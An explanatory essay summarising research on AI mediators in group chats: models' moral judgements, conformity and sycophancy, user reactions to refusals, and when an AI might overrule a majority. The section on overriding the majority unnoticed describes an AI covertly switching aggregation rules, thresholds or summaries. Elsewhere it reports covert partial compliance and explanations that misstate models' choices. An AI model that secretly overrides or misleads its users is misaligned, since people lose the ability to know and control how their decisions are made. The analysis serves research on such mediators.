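*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify hard moral questions. The researchers asked nine models to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney that both needed. The patients differed in age, drinking habits, number of dependants and similar traits. The researchers compared the models' choices with those of people in earlier studies.

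When one patient was better placed on every trait, more than 90% of people typically made the same choice, and so did the models. When each patient was better placed on some traits and people disagreed, most models often preferred the patient whom most people had rejected. Some models also based every choice on one trait. Both DeepSeek models always preferred the younger patient, however ill that patient was or however much they drank, whereas people made exceptions.

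The models' answers also varied far less than people's. Across 14 scenarios, 17% of human answers went against the most popular choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of model answers, depending on the model. In another experiment, both people and models could flip a coin instead of choosing. People used this option in most scenarios, but the models almost never did, even when the researchers reworded it as "I need more information".

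The team then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. This raised one model's accuracy in predicting people's choices from 58% to 77%. The models also began to flip coins, but mostly in different cases from people. Over 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

These are stylised choices between strangers, not disputes among colleagues. The result is still a problem for any mediator that relies on log-odds weights, because the AI's weight should shrink when it is less likely to be right. If an AI sounds equally sure about framing a cleaner and about how far a team should travel to find an accessible hotel, the group can't tell from its confidence which judgement is more likely to be right.

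### Committees of models

A developer might hope to get better judgements by having several copies of a model discuss a case. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tried this with six models in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. Each model first rated alone, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to harm one person for the benefit of others. Copies of the model then discussed the same dilemma in pairs or threes for six rounds.

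In dilemmas where someone harms a person directly, such as pushing one person to save five, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. The odds of a higher acceptability rating were about 1.8 times as great in groups as alone. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

Groups of people shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. Earlier research found that people in groups give more weight to consequences, whereas some of the models became less sensitive to moral rules and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. The size of the effect won't carry over to booking a lodge, which has little in common with pushing a man off a bridge. The direction is still worrying, because the group in the access case must also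 decide whether one person should be made worse off so that several can gain. A committee of models may side with the four more readily than one model would.

### Does the AI resist the majority or join it?

The earlier calculation gave the AI a fixed view that it held whatever the members thought. In practice, it reads their messages first.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, to measure how readily models conform to a group. Each model answered each question alone, then again after six other agents had all given the same wrong answer. The study tested 11 models and compared the largest from each of five families more closely. These five abandoned an average of 23.5% of their correct answers, from 10% for Llama 3.1 to about 40% for Gemma 2.

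The agents' track record in BenchForm affected whether the five models kept their correct answers. When the agents had answered earlier questions correctly and then gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned 31% of their correct answers. When the agents had been wrong earlier and then gave the right answer, the models abandoned 47%, apparently because they had stopped trusting anything the agents endorsed. An assistant that has worked with the same team for months could also come to trust or distrust the team too much. However, BenchForm doesn't test moral questions, and its models are from 2024 or earlier.

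Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested something closer to the mediator's task. They asked six open-weight models whether content from six datasets was harmful. One of the datasets covers the morality of everyday actions. Each model judged an item alone and then again after a message in which six invented peers gave the wrong verdict or, in a control condition, abstained. All six models called the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when they answered alone and unsafe after the peers called it unsafe.

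The average model wrongly flagged 56.5% of harmless items when its peers were silent and 87.5% when they were wrong. When Hu and Qu combined the six models' verdicts by majority vote, the share of harmless items flagged rose from 43% to 100%. The message had made most of the models more likely to be wrong than right, so voting made the error almost certain, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for such voters.

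The models adopted their peers' verdict about 75% of the time when it was "unsafe" but only 17% of the time when it was "safe". If this holds for mediators, four colleagues who insist that a harmful plan is fine might have little effect on the AI. The AI would be more likely to side with a group that wrongly condemns something harmless, such as a clumsy joke by a member whom the mediator might need to protect.

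A claim of seniority affected the models differently. When a single "senior" reviewer called harmful content safe, one model gave up 99% of its correct verdicts, another gave up 76%, and two gave up none. In an office, the manager's opinion may therefore sway the AI more than the vote does. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conformed more to a wrong majority when the prompt said the majority's members had a safety credential. In simple visual tasks, Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026) found that models followed wrong answers from "scientists" or "judges" more than from "kids".

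Newer models don't consistently do better. Hu and Qu ran a smaller test on OpenAI models, with about 40 harmless items from each of three datasets. Depending on the dataset, GPT-4.1 mini switched to "unsafe" in 8% to 20% of cases, and the later GPT-5.4 mini in 12% to 58%.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models yield more readily when the pressure is towards the right answer. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured one of two answers, and collected 972,000 responses. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers and abandoned 32% of their right ones. On moral questions both figures were 37%, so the models were as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. Asking models to reason first made them yield more in both directions, and telling them to ignore outside opinion made them yield less in both.

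The moral half of this result is hard to interpret because, before any pressure, the models got only 50.3% of the moral questions right, about what they would get by guessing. If their first answers had no connection with the answer key, pressure towards the key's answers would work as well as pressure away from them. Other researchers have found much higher agreement between models and people on moral questions, so the experiment's format may explain the low score. The experiment shows that many models change their moral answers easily, but it is weaker evidence that they can't tell good pressure from bad.

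An AI is sometimes right to yield to the group, because the members may have noticed something it missed. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) recorded eight models' own moral judgements, then tracked how the models revised them as the conditions of disagreement changed. It treats giving way to users as part of how models update their beliefs in general, and suggests that remedies for sycophancy can separate sound revision from capitulation.

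A dissenter may help the AI hold its position. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people were much less likely to go along with a wrong majority when they had a single ally. If models respond the same way, the fifth colleague's objection could make the AI more willing to speak up. In the cleaner case the AI has no ally, because the only person likely to object isn't in the chat.

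### Telling users what they want to hear

Chatbots also tend to side with whoever they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes moral sycophancy as affirming whichever side of a conflict the user is on. If the four colleagues and the fifth each consulted such a model privately, each side would hear that it was right. The model can't agree with both sides so easily in a shared chat, and no one has established whom it would favour there. In the case about the cleaner, all five people in the chat are users and the cleaner is not, so the model may favour them over her.

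A model can recognise a wrong and still not say so. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge people's accounts of their own conflicts and then, separately, reply to the people who wrote them. The replies were more agreeable or non-committal than the judgements. An AI mediator that scores well on a test of moral judgement may therefore still fail to tell a group clearly that its decision is wrong.

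Members may also push back after the AI has flagged something. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every raw model deferred to claims in its prompt. Dropping an answer when the user objected was largely absent from the raw models but present in every version with further training. So the chat may sway a model before it forms a view, and the model may then abandon that view when someone objects.

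Getting the AI's judgement before it sees anyone's opinion could limit both problems. Hu and Qu recommend testing designs that keep each model's context separate, since their follow-up instructions only partly undid the peers' effect. In the model they examined most closely, an instruction to think independently restored 44% of the verdicts that had changed. A developer could give a separate copy of the mediator the facts of the plan, including the steps and the wheelchair, but leave out the votes and arguments. Its verdict would be more independent of the members' views, which the log-odds formula also requires.

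### Where the AI deserves most trust

Models are probably most reliable on settled norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models predicted the average human rating of everyday behaviour better than nearly every individual participant did. The comparison favours the models a little, because one person's ratings differ from the average. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of moral questions. Models did less well on questions about justice, which a mediator will often face, and two of the open models matched the majority on only 73% of them. But the norm against blaming an innocent person for damage you caused is among the most settled. If an AI objects to the message about the cleaner, the five have no good reason to think it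 has misjudged the ethics.

Facts about consequences are the next best ground. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, models that were more accurate on factual questions tended to resist misleading pushes better and to favour correct pushes over misleading ones more strongly. Under pressure, GPT-4o abandoned 6% of its correct factual answers and corrected 21% of its wrong ones. The group can also check a factual claim, such as that the lodge's entrance has six steps or that the avalanche forecast is level 4, and the AI's general accuracy then matters little. Predictions about particular people are less reliable, such as whether the cleaner would be dismissed or whether the fifth friend would mind a week of teasing.

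The AI's verdict deserves much less weight on contested values. In the kidney study, models differed from people most in the cases where people disagreed with each other, and their answers gave little sign that these cases were hard. When colleagues disagree about how far to travel for an accessible hotel, the AI can set out who each choice would burden and how, but its own preference may come from giving one consideration absolute priority.

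The AI is most likely to know less than the rest of the group about local context. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' judgements with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who judged 15 everyday behaviours in 10 situations each. The models made societies look more alike than they are. A single team or group of friends can differ from its society as much as societies differ from one another, and it produces far less text for a model to learn from.

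Models may also misread how people deal with bad behaviour. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models expect people to punish and intervene more than people do, whereas human participants preferred restraint. An AI with that expectation could mistake friendly mockery about a skipped climb for bullying, or treat a private arrangement between colleagues as an injustice. For example, the fifth colleague may have told the others weeks ago that they would rather join by video, and everyone in the chat might know this except the AI.

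## How do groups react when an AI objects, refuses or overrules them?

A search of research preprints found no experiment in which an AI overruled a real group's vote because the choice wronged somebody, though one may exist elsewhere. In such an experiment, researchers would record what the members said about being overruled, whether they kept using the AI and what they finally did. The evidence so far comes from related events: an AI that argues with a group, an AI that won't answer a question, an AI that enforces a company's rules, and a vote that goes against the participants.

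These experiments also measure different reactions, including whether people approve of what the AI did, trust it, keep using it or change their decision. One reaction doesn't guarantee another. A group can find an objection annoying and still switch to the hotel, or thank the AI for its concern and still book the lodge. Most of the studies have people fill in questionnaires within minutes, which show little about whether a team would still be using the assistant a month later.

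### Arguing with the majority

In a South Korean experiment on office hierarchies, groups were more satisfied with their discussions when an AI argued with them. For *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) divided 48 people into groups of four and randomly assigned three members of each group to be "seniors" and the fourth to be a "junior". The junior expected lower pay unless the seniors awarded a bonus, which made disagreement risky, although everyone was eventually paid the same. The groups chatted online for 20 minutes about which candidate to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer an ambitious one.

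Each group completed one task without AI and the other with an AI devil's advocate, which argued against whatever the group favoured. About every eight messages, the AI acknowledged the prevailing view and then gently questioned it. With the AI present, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. The juniors' rating of the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96, a larger increase than the seniors'. Psychological safety, the feeling that you can disagree without suffering for it, increased slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. One junior felt less alone because the AI disagreed too. A senior found the AI a useful prompt at first but increasingly ignored it.

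So people don't necessarily resent an AI that contradicts them. But the study compared having the AI with having no AI at all, and some of the improvement may have come from having a novel participant in the chat. Preferring the safer contractor was also nothing to be ashamed of. Telling a group "this shuts out your colleague" implies that someone has behaved badly, unlike questioning every leading option.

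*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) also made disagreement part of an AI's fixed role. It compared 31 groups of three students with 62 groups of two students and an AI teammate, which was either empathetic and keen on consensus or analytical and sceptical. By contrast, when an AI mediator helps a team for weeks and then objects once, its objection may carry more weight because it is rare, or cause more offence because nobody expected it.

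People can also decide better with an AI while enjoying the experience less. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, asked 350 people in 120 groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw an AI model's prediction, discussed the case, and decided by majority. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of the model's training data, so it was right about them only 48% of the time, compared with 66% overall. A separate AI devil's advocate challenged the majority's initial view in some groups and the model's prediction in others. It either asked a few questions at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion.

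Groups were most accurate when the devil's advocate kept challenging the model's prediction, but members of these groups gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings. They were only slightly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Challenging the majority made no significant difference to how well groups used the prediction. However, only 17 groups had a devil's advocate that kept arguing with the majority, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

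A developer who tuned an AI mediator to raise the ratings users give it might therefore remove the objections that helped those users most. Chiang and colleagues could detect the benefit because they had records of whether each defendant reoffended, but nobody has a comparable record of whether a group should have booked the lodge.

### Speaking for the dissenter

An AI can also pass on a dissenter's objection instead of making its own. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) compared the two approaches with 96 people in 24 groups. Matching scores suggest that half of these people are the 48 from the 2025 paper, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence about counterarguments. In the other 12 groups, the junior could write to the AI privately. The AI paraphrased the junior's messages and posted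 them as its own opinion, mixed in with counterarguments it had generated. The seniors didn't know about the private channel, so they couldn't tell that some of the AI's remarks came from the junior.

The researchers expected this disguise to make juniors feel safer, but it made them feel less safe. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI relays the junior's messages |
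| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Fairness of the AI | not applicable | 5.58 | 4.00 |

The "No AI" column combines all 24 juniors, while each of the other columns covers 12. This probably explains why psychological safety looks slightly lower with counterarguments than without AI. In the 2025 paper, the juniors who received counterarguments averaged only 3.67 without the AI. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between individuals, the estimated effect was a 1.4-point fall from relaying and almost no change from counterarguments. The seniors' ratings barely changed in either condition.

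The interviews suggest why relaying backfired. Some juniors had hoped that an argument from the AI would get more attention than one from them, but the seniors often dismissed it. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. This hurt nobody in the group when the AI had generated the counterargument itself, but a junior whose message was relayed saw their own argument fail and couldn't defend it without revealing that they had written it.

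Other features of the system may have contributed. Juniors had to wait for the AI's next turn, and the discussion might have moved on by then. Some found it tiring to write to the AI while following the chat, and others worried about who would be responsible if a paraphrased argument changed the decision. Juniors with the private channel typed more, about 709 characters on average compared with 578 without AI, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The amount a dissenter writes may therefore be a misleading measure of whether an AI mediator is helping.

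In the access case, relaying would give the fifth colleague little anonymity, because only one member of the group uses a wheelchair. The AI could instead mention the steps itself, since they are a fact about the building, and privately ask the colleague whether they want to add anything under their own name. That would leave the colleague in control of their argument. Neither condition in the experiment tested this combination.

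There is little sign that the AI changed the groups' decisions, and one junior thought that if the result would be the same, the group might as well decide without it. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time across the whole experiment, but that figure includes sessions without AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the objections. It also doesn't show that the AI failed, because the junior's option was no more correct than the seniors'. An objection that points out a specific fact, such as a flight of steps, might change more votes than a general invitation to reconsider.

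### Can an AI change people's moral judgements?

An AI that gives reasons may influence moral judgements about as much as a human majority does. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person can save several others. A control group answered without outside influence. Some participants joined a video call with six actors, most of whom answered before them. Others heard a synthesised voice that they believed came from an autonomous AI, though an experimenter was playing recordings. The voice gave either a bare answer or an answer with one or two sentences of moral reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the supposed AI gave answers that conflicted with common moral views.

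The researchers found no significant difference in influence between the human majority and the AI that gave reasons, while the AI that gave no reasons had less influence. With roughly 40 people in each condition, this doesn't prove that the first two were equally influential. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the paper's account of its conformity score is confusing. It describes the score as distance from the control group's answers, but treats a small distance as conformity to sources that contradicted those answers.

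Participants answered aloud and also in writing on individual forms. On the video call with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones. With the AI, 2.6% differed when it gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. People seem to have gone along with the actors in public while keeping their own opinions, and to have felt little need to pretend with the AI. "What is AI going to do to me?" asked one participant, who pointed out that a crowd might judge them.

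Researchers interviewed 20 people from each of the three conditions and used all but three of the recordings. People who had faced the human majority described anxiety and fear of disapproval. Those who had heard the AI's answers without reasons tended to dismiss it as soulless or poorly trained. Those who had heard its reasons often saw it as a guide to the correct answer, but still felt the decision was their own. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons genuinely changed people's moral judgements. That may be true of their judgements at the time, but people gave their written answers straight after their spoken ones, so these answers can't show that any change lasted.

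These results are another reason for an AI mediator to state the specific fact behind a flag, such as the six steps, because a group can easily dismiss "this seems unfair" on its own as a machine's opinion. But reasons can also make a bad judgement persuasive. The supposed AI in the experiment argued for answers that most people would reject, and real models' moral verdicts can change with the wording of a question.

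A flag sets the AI against a human majority, which the experiment never did. A colleague might find the AI's objection convincing and still say "lodge" in front of the others. The flag would then look useless in the chat even though it had changed somebody's mind. A private second vote would test its effect better.

### When the AI won't help

Most research on refusals concerns one person using a chatbot. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, showed 480 Americans a chatbot's answers to requests that could be innocent or harmful depending on the motive. For example, participants asking for classic jokes might imagine that they were compiling a light-hearted book, or that they wanted material to offend people with. The answers took one of five forms:

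- a bare refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered something related instead
- partial compliance, which gave general information without usable details
- full compliance

People reacted worst to bare refusals and less badly when the AI gave reasons or alternatives. Partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a bare refusal did. An earlier study by Wester and colleagues also found that brief denials frustrated people more than informative or redirecting ones, according to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026). But the participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. The five who want to blame the cleaner would presumably rate their assistant highest if it wrote the accusation. User approval therefore can't help decide when an AI should refuse, though it may help decide how the AI should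 do it.

Partial compliance also raises a problem of honesty. Zheng and colleagues define it as an answer that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and never states that the AI is refusing. If the five ask for a message blaming the cleaner and the AI writes a vague note about "an incident in the room", they might think it did its best but wrote badly. The AI would then come close to covertly changing their decision.

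An honest AI would say, "I'll write a message reporting the damage, but I won't say that the cleaner caused it." This is closer to the study's refusals with an alternative than to its partial compliance, so it will probably be less popular than the vague note. That seems acceptable, because the group then knows what the AI has declined to do.

Participants' reactions were more closely related to whether the answer matched their expectations than to the motive they were imagining. But they judged the match after seeing the answer, so people who disliked the answer may also have called it unexpected. Still, the result gives some support for telling a group at the start what the AI won't do.

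Explaining refusals helps less when they are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 responses from an AI system, of which none, two or four were refusals. With two refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

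The refusals had less effect on participants' opinion of the system as a whole. Participants answered 13 questions about qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, and about whether they intended to use the system in future. Average ratings were about the same whether the system never refused, refused twice or refused four times. People can evidently be irritated by a refusal without rejecting the AI, at least within one session. However, the study didn't measure whether participants went on to use the system, and the refusals didn't delay any real task.

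Participants also judged the answers the system did give to be no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. This experiment therefore doesn't support the hope that an AI which sometimes says no will seem more trustworthy when it says yes.

The AI in this study refused because it had too little information or conflicting information, so it wasn't criticising anyone. People may react worse to moral refusals. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work by Pasch, which found that users substantially penalised refusals on ethical grounds. Nahar and colleagues also found that people with a strong need for definite answers rated the refusing systems below the one that never refused. Their questionnaire treats irritation at a lone dissenter in a group as one sign of this trait, so a member who has it might resent both the AI's refusal and the colleague it was meant to protect.

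Robots may also receive commands that they shouldn't carry out. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presented 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, with stories in which a robot received an unsafe command and either obeyed, refused out of concern for people, or refused and proposed a safer alternative. Participants rated the robot on measures including trustworthiness and blame. In the accompanying simulations, a simulated person's trust score was 0.98 for a trained robot that refused about 19 times per episode and 0.16 for one that always obeyed. But the real people who rated refusing chatbots did not trust them more for refusing.

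*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) looked at what a robot should ask when a request is both unclear and morally dubious. In the study, 81 Americans each watched one of two videos of a robot responding to someone alone in an office who thinks they deserve a bonus. A practical question can imply consent, which is a problem for AI mediators too. If the five propose to blame the cleaner and the AI asks who should receive the message, it has more or less agreed to write it. An AI with an ethical objection should therefore raise it before asking about details.

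### Enforcing rules that people have already accepted

People may be more willing to accept a refusal if the AI is applying a rule they already share. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deciding what is right from moral compliance, which means upholding norms set by others. In four of the paper's five studies, participants read about a company that had assigned either an AI or a human to check its ethical conduct. The stories mentioned a financial temptation to cut corners, such as executives' pay depending on profits.

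The companies that used an AI checker got better ratings than those that used a human one. In Study 1, people's intention to buy a company's athletic shoes averaged 4.88 out of 7 with an AI checker and 4.53 with a human one. The AI had a similar advantage in Study 2, which covered milk and T-shirts, even though participants read that the company would halt operations whenever the checker flagged a problem. The gap was wider in Study 3, which concerned a bank (5.24 against 4.21). Participants also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (an average of 3.02 against 4.36 for the human).

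The proposed explanation for the AI's advantage is that an AI has no bonus to protect and so no reason to ignore ethical problems. In Study 4, some of the 601 participants were told that the checker, whether AI or human, had previously put profit ahead of ethics. If the explanation were right, this should have reduced the AI's advantage, but ratings of both checkers fell by about the same amount and the AI kept its small lead. Participants still suspected the human of ulterior motives more than they did the AI, so the explanation may be right.

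Study 5 asked 302 people whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing labour standards and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. People were more open to an AI that enforces rules than to one that makes moral decisions, but both averages leaned towards the human. When participants explained their answers, 35% of those considering enforcement mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those considering moral decisions. Those considering moral decisions were more likely to say that moral questions need a human (52% against 33%).

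These participants were judging companies from the outside, and the AI hadn't stopped any plan of theirs. People who approve of an AI overruling others may feel differently when it overrules them. In most of the studies, the human alternative also had a financial conflict of interest, which a friend organising a weekend usually doesn't. The group in the cleaner case does have a motive to bend the rules, since all five want to avoid blame. Such a group would benefit most from an impartial check but is also the least likely to welcome one.

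The distinction could still help an AI mediator. If the five colleagues had agreed beforehand not to book a place that a member can't enter, the AI could hold them to their own rule when the lodge won the vote. They should find that easier to accept than being told the AI considers their choice unfair.

This works only if the rule is specific enough to apply without much moral judgement. If the group has only agreed to be considerate, an AI that cites the agreement to reject the lodge is making the moral decision itself. And some groups will never adopt the rule they need. For example, the five who damaged the room won't agree in advance not to frame anyone.

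### When the majority loses

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent." Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether an AI system could strengthen it. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three workplace policies, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. However people voted, the simulated result went against them. Before seeing the result, about half explored a display of other people's positions and listened to recordings of those people describing their lives. About half of all participants had also given an AI a long interview about their own experiences.

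The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the result rose by only 0.34, and the evidence for that increase was weaker (p = 0.06). Support for the policies didn't change meaningfully, so people could trust a decision more without agreeing with it.

The AI interview made participants feel more heard, but it didn't significantly raise their trust. Interviewed participants also gained less trust from the display, perhaps because they felt more invested and took the defeat harder. In follow-up conversations, one person admitted they would feel heard only if the vote went their way. An AI mediator that interviews everyone at length and then overrules them might cause the same disappointment.

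The four colleagues who voted for the lodge might find it easier to give it up if they understood how the steps affect the fifth colleague, provided that colleague wants to talk about it. But the experiment's participants believed they had been outvoted, and one of them accepted the result because it was "what the majority wanted". The four colleagues would not have that reason to accept an ethical override, because they would know they had won the vote. They could also encourage one another's anger and remove the AI from the chat. The experiment therefore probably makes an override look easier to accept than it would be.

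A group's acceptance of an override doesn't show that the override was right. Fulay and colleagues chose which profiles each person saw so that the display matched the predetermined result. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. This was a reasonable way to make sure everyone experienced a loss, but it means trust rose in a process whose outcome the researchers had fixed. An AI mediator could use the same technique to make its own override look popular.

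Resentment is equally poor evidence that an override was wrong. Four climbers might be furious because an AI cancelled a trip they had every right to take, and five people might be just as furious because it refused to help them lie. Both groups could give the AI identical scores in a satisfaction survey, so telling the false override from the justified refusal requires looking at the facts about the two plans.

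Reactions matter more when choosing how the AI should intervene. If the four colleagues remove the AI and book the lodge, the fifth colleague is no better off, and the AI can't raise concerns next time. If a specific reason and a private vote would have persuaded two of them, a blunt refusal was a mistake even though the concern was sound. In the cleaner's case, persuasion matters less because the AI has good reason not to write the accusation even if the five never agree.

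These experiments surveyed users, participants and shoppers, but no outsiders in the cleaner's position. A refusal that angered five users but kept an innocent person in her job could therefore look like a failure in all of their ratings.

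## Can an AI override the majority without anyone noticing?

People can object to an override only if they know about it. If the AI mediator books the hotel and tells the five colleagues that it was the best fit for the group, all five may thank the mediator without realizing that it overrode the majority.

The simplest way for an AI to override the majority unnoticed is to switch the aggregation rule. Suppose the colleagues have asked for the Additive rule, under which the lodge wins 34 to 32. The AI applies the Least Misery rule instead, which picks the hotel, and reports only the winner. Each colleague knows only their own rating, so the result looks plausible to all of them.

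A smaller change can have the same effect. Approval voting counts how many ratings exceed a threshold. If the threshold is 5, the hotel wins 5 to 4, because everyone rated it above 5. If the threshold is 6, the lodge wins 4 to 1. Both thresholds sound reasonable, and whoever chooses between them decides which option wins.

### Lists and summaries

Controlling the agenda alone is also sometimes enough to control a group's decision, researchers concluded in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The paper grew out of a flying club's vote on which aircraft to own, and the researchers were members with their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. But *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) explains that under some conditions, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote wins whatever the agenda. The lodge beats the hotel 4 to 1, so reordering the votes probably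 wouldn't defeat it. The AI would have to leave it off the list, and whoever suggested it might notice.

A slanted summary is harder to spot. An AI can give three sentences to the fifth colleague's objection and one to the other four colleagues' reasons without writing anything false. Human mediators have done something similar. *Selective Facilitation* (1989), a study of tape-recorded divorce mediation in the United Kingdom, identified a technique mediators may use to steer clients in directions they have chosen for them, while claiming to be neutral. Anyone in a group chat can compare the AI's summary with the original messages, but people ask for a summary to avoid reading them.

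### Who chooses the rule?

An AI can also choose the rule for combining ratings without intending to deceive. If nobody has named a rule, an AI that recommends a single place has already chosen one. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, August 2026) tested how often models do this without asking.

Each problem gave a model two people's ratings of five options and asked for one joint choice. Du generated 1,000 sets of ratings at random and took another 1,000 from pairs of MovieLens users who had rated the same films. In 600 of each 1,000, the Additive rule and the Least Misery rule picked different winners. Three models answered every problem under three conditions, which produced 18,000 responses:

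- Unspecified: the user asked for a recommendation and didn't mention who should choose the rule.
- Kept: the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to ask first if reasonable approaches led to different choices.
- Delegated: the user let the model choose a reasonable approach and asked for a brief explanation.

In one problem, the first person rated options A to E 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second rated them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. Option C has the highest total, 10, but the first person gave it only a 1. Option D has the highest minimum rating, 4. When the user let the model choose, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus picked C, and Claude Sonnet 5 picked D.

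The table covers the problems on which the two rules disagreed. The last four rows show how often models chose the Additive winner when they picked an option. Nearly all the other picks were the Least Misery winner.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picked one option, unspecified | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Picked one option, kept | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
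| Picked one option, delegated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Additive winner, unspecified, random ratings | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Additive winner, unspecified, film ratings | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Additive winner, delegated, random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Additive winner, delegated, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

When nobody had mentioned the rule, the models almost always settled the matter themselves, and did so differently from one another. A company that switches models may therefore change how its teams' preferences are combined without anyone deciding to. The same model can also answer an identical prompt differently. When Du repeated prompts, GPT changed its pick in 8% of cases, Qwen in 10% and Claude in 20%.

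The models could apply both rules. When Du told them which one to use, they found the right winner in all 1,500 trials. When users kept the choice, in at least 99.9% of responses the models explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. If both people had the same favourite, the models just recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Du's problems involved only two people, so there was no majority to override, and the models worked from numbers in a single exchange. The audit also doesn't show that the models hid anything. In the problem above, GPT explained that option C maximised the total preference. But a user who doesn't know that another common rule would pick D can't tell from this explanation that there was a choice between rules.

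### Can you trust the explanation?

*Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) compared models' explanations with their choices. Four small open models produced top-ten lists for 1,500 invented groups of four people and explained each list in plain language. Most of the models' lists resembled those produced by the Additive rule, which adds up members' ratings, and the explanations most often mentioned averaging. Adding and averaging give the same ranking when every member has rated every item, so to this extent the explanations matched the lists.

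Other explanations fit the models' lists less well. With 25 items to choose from, Gemma 3's lists were closest to those of a rule based on the highest rating from any one member, yet 74% of its explanations described averaging. In 76% of Llama 3.1's explanations, popularity was cited but not defined. With 75 items, 64% of Mistral NeMo's explanations mentioned diversity, which is not part of the Additive rule. The models may have used these extra criteria or only mentioned them, and a group reading the explanation couldn't tell which.

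An AI may also depart from the agreed rule by mistake. According to *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025), by the same researchers, models generally became less accurate at applying a stated rule when there were about 100 ratings or more, as when five colleagues each rate 20 places. Ordinary software can add up the ratings reliably, so an AI mediator doesn't need to.

### The charity experiments

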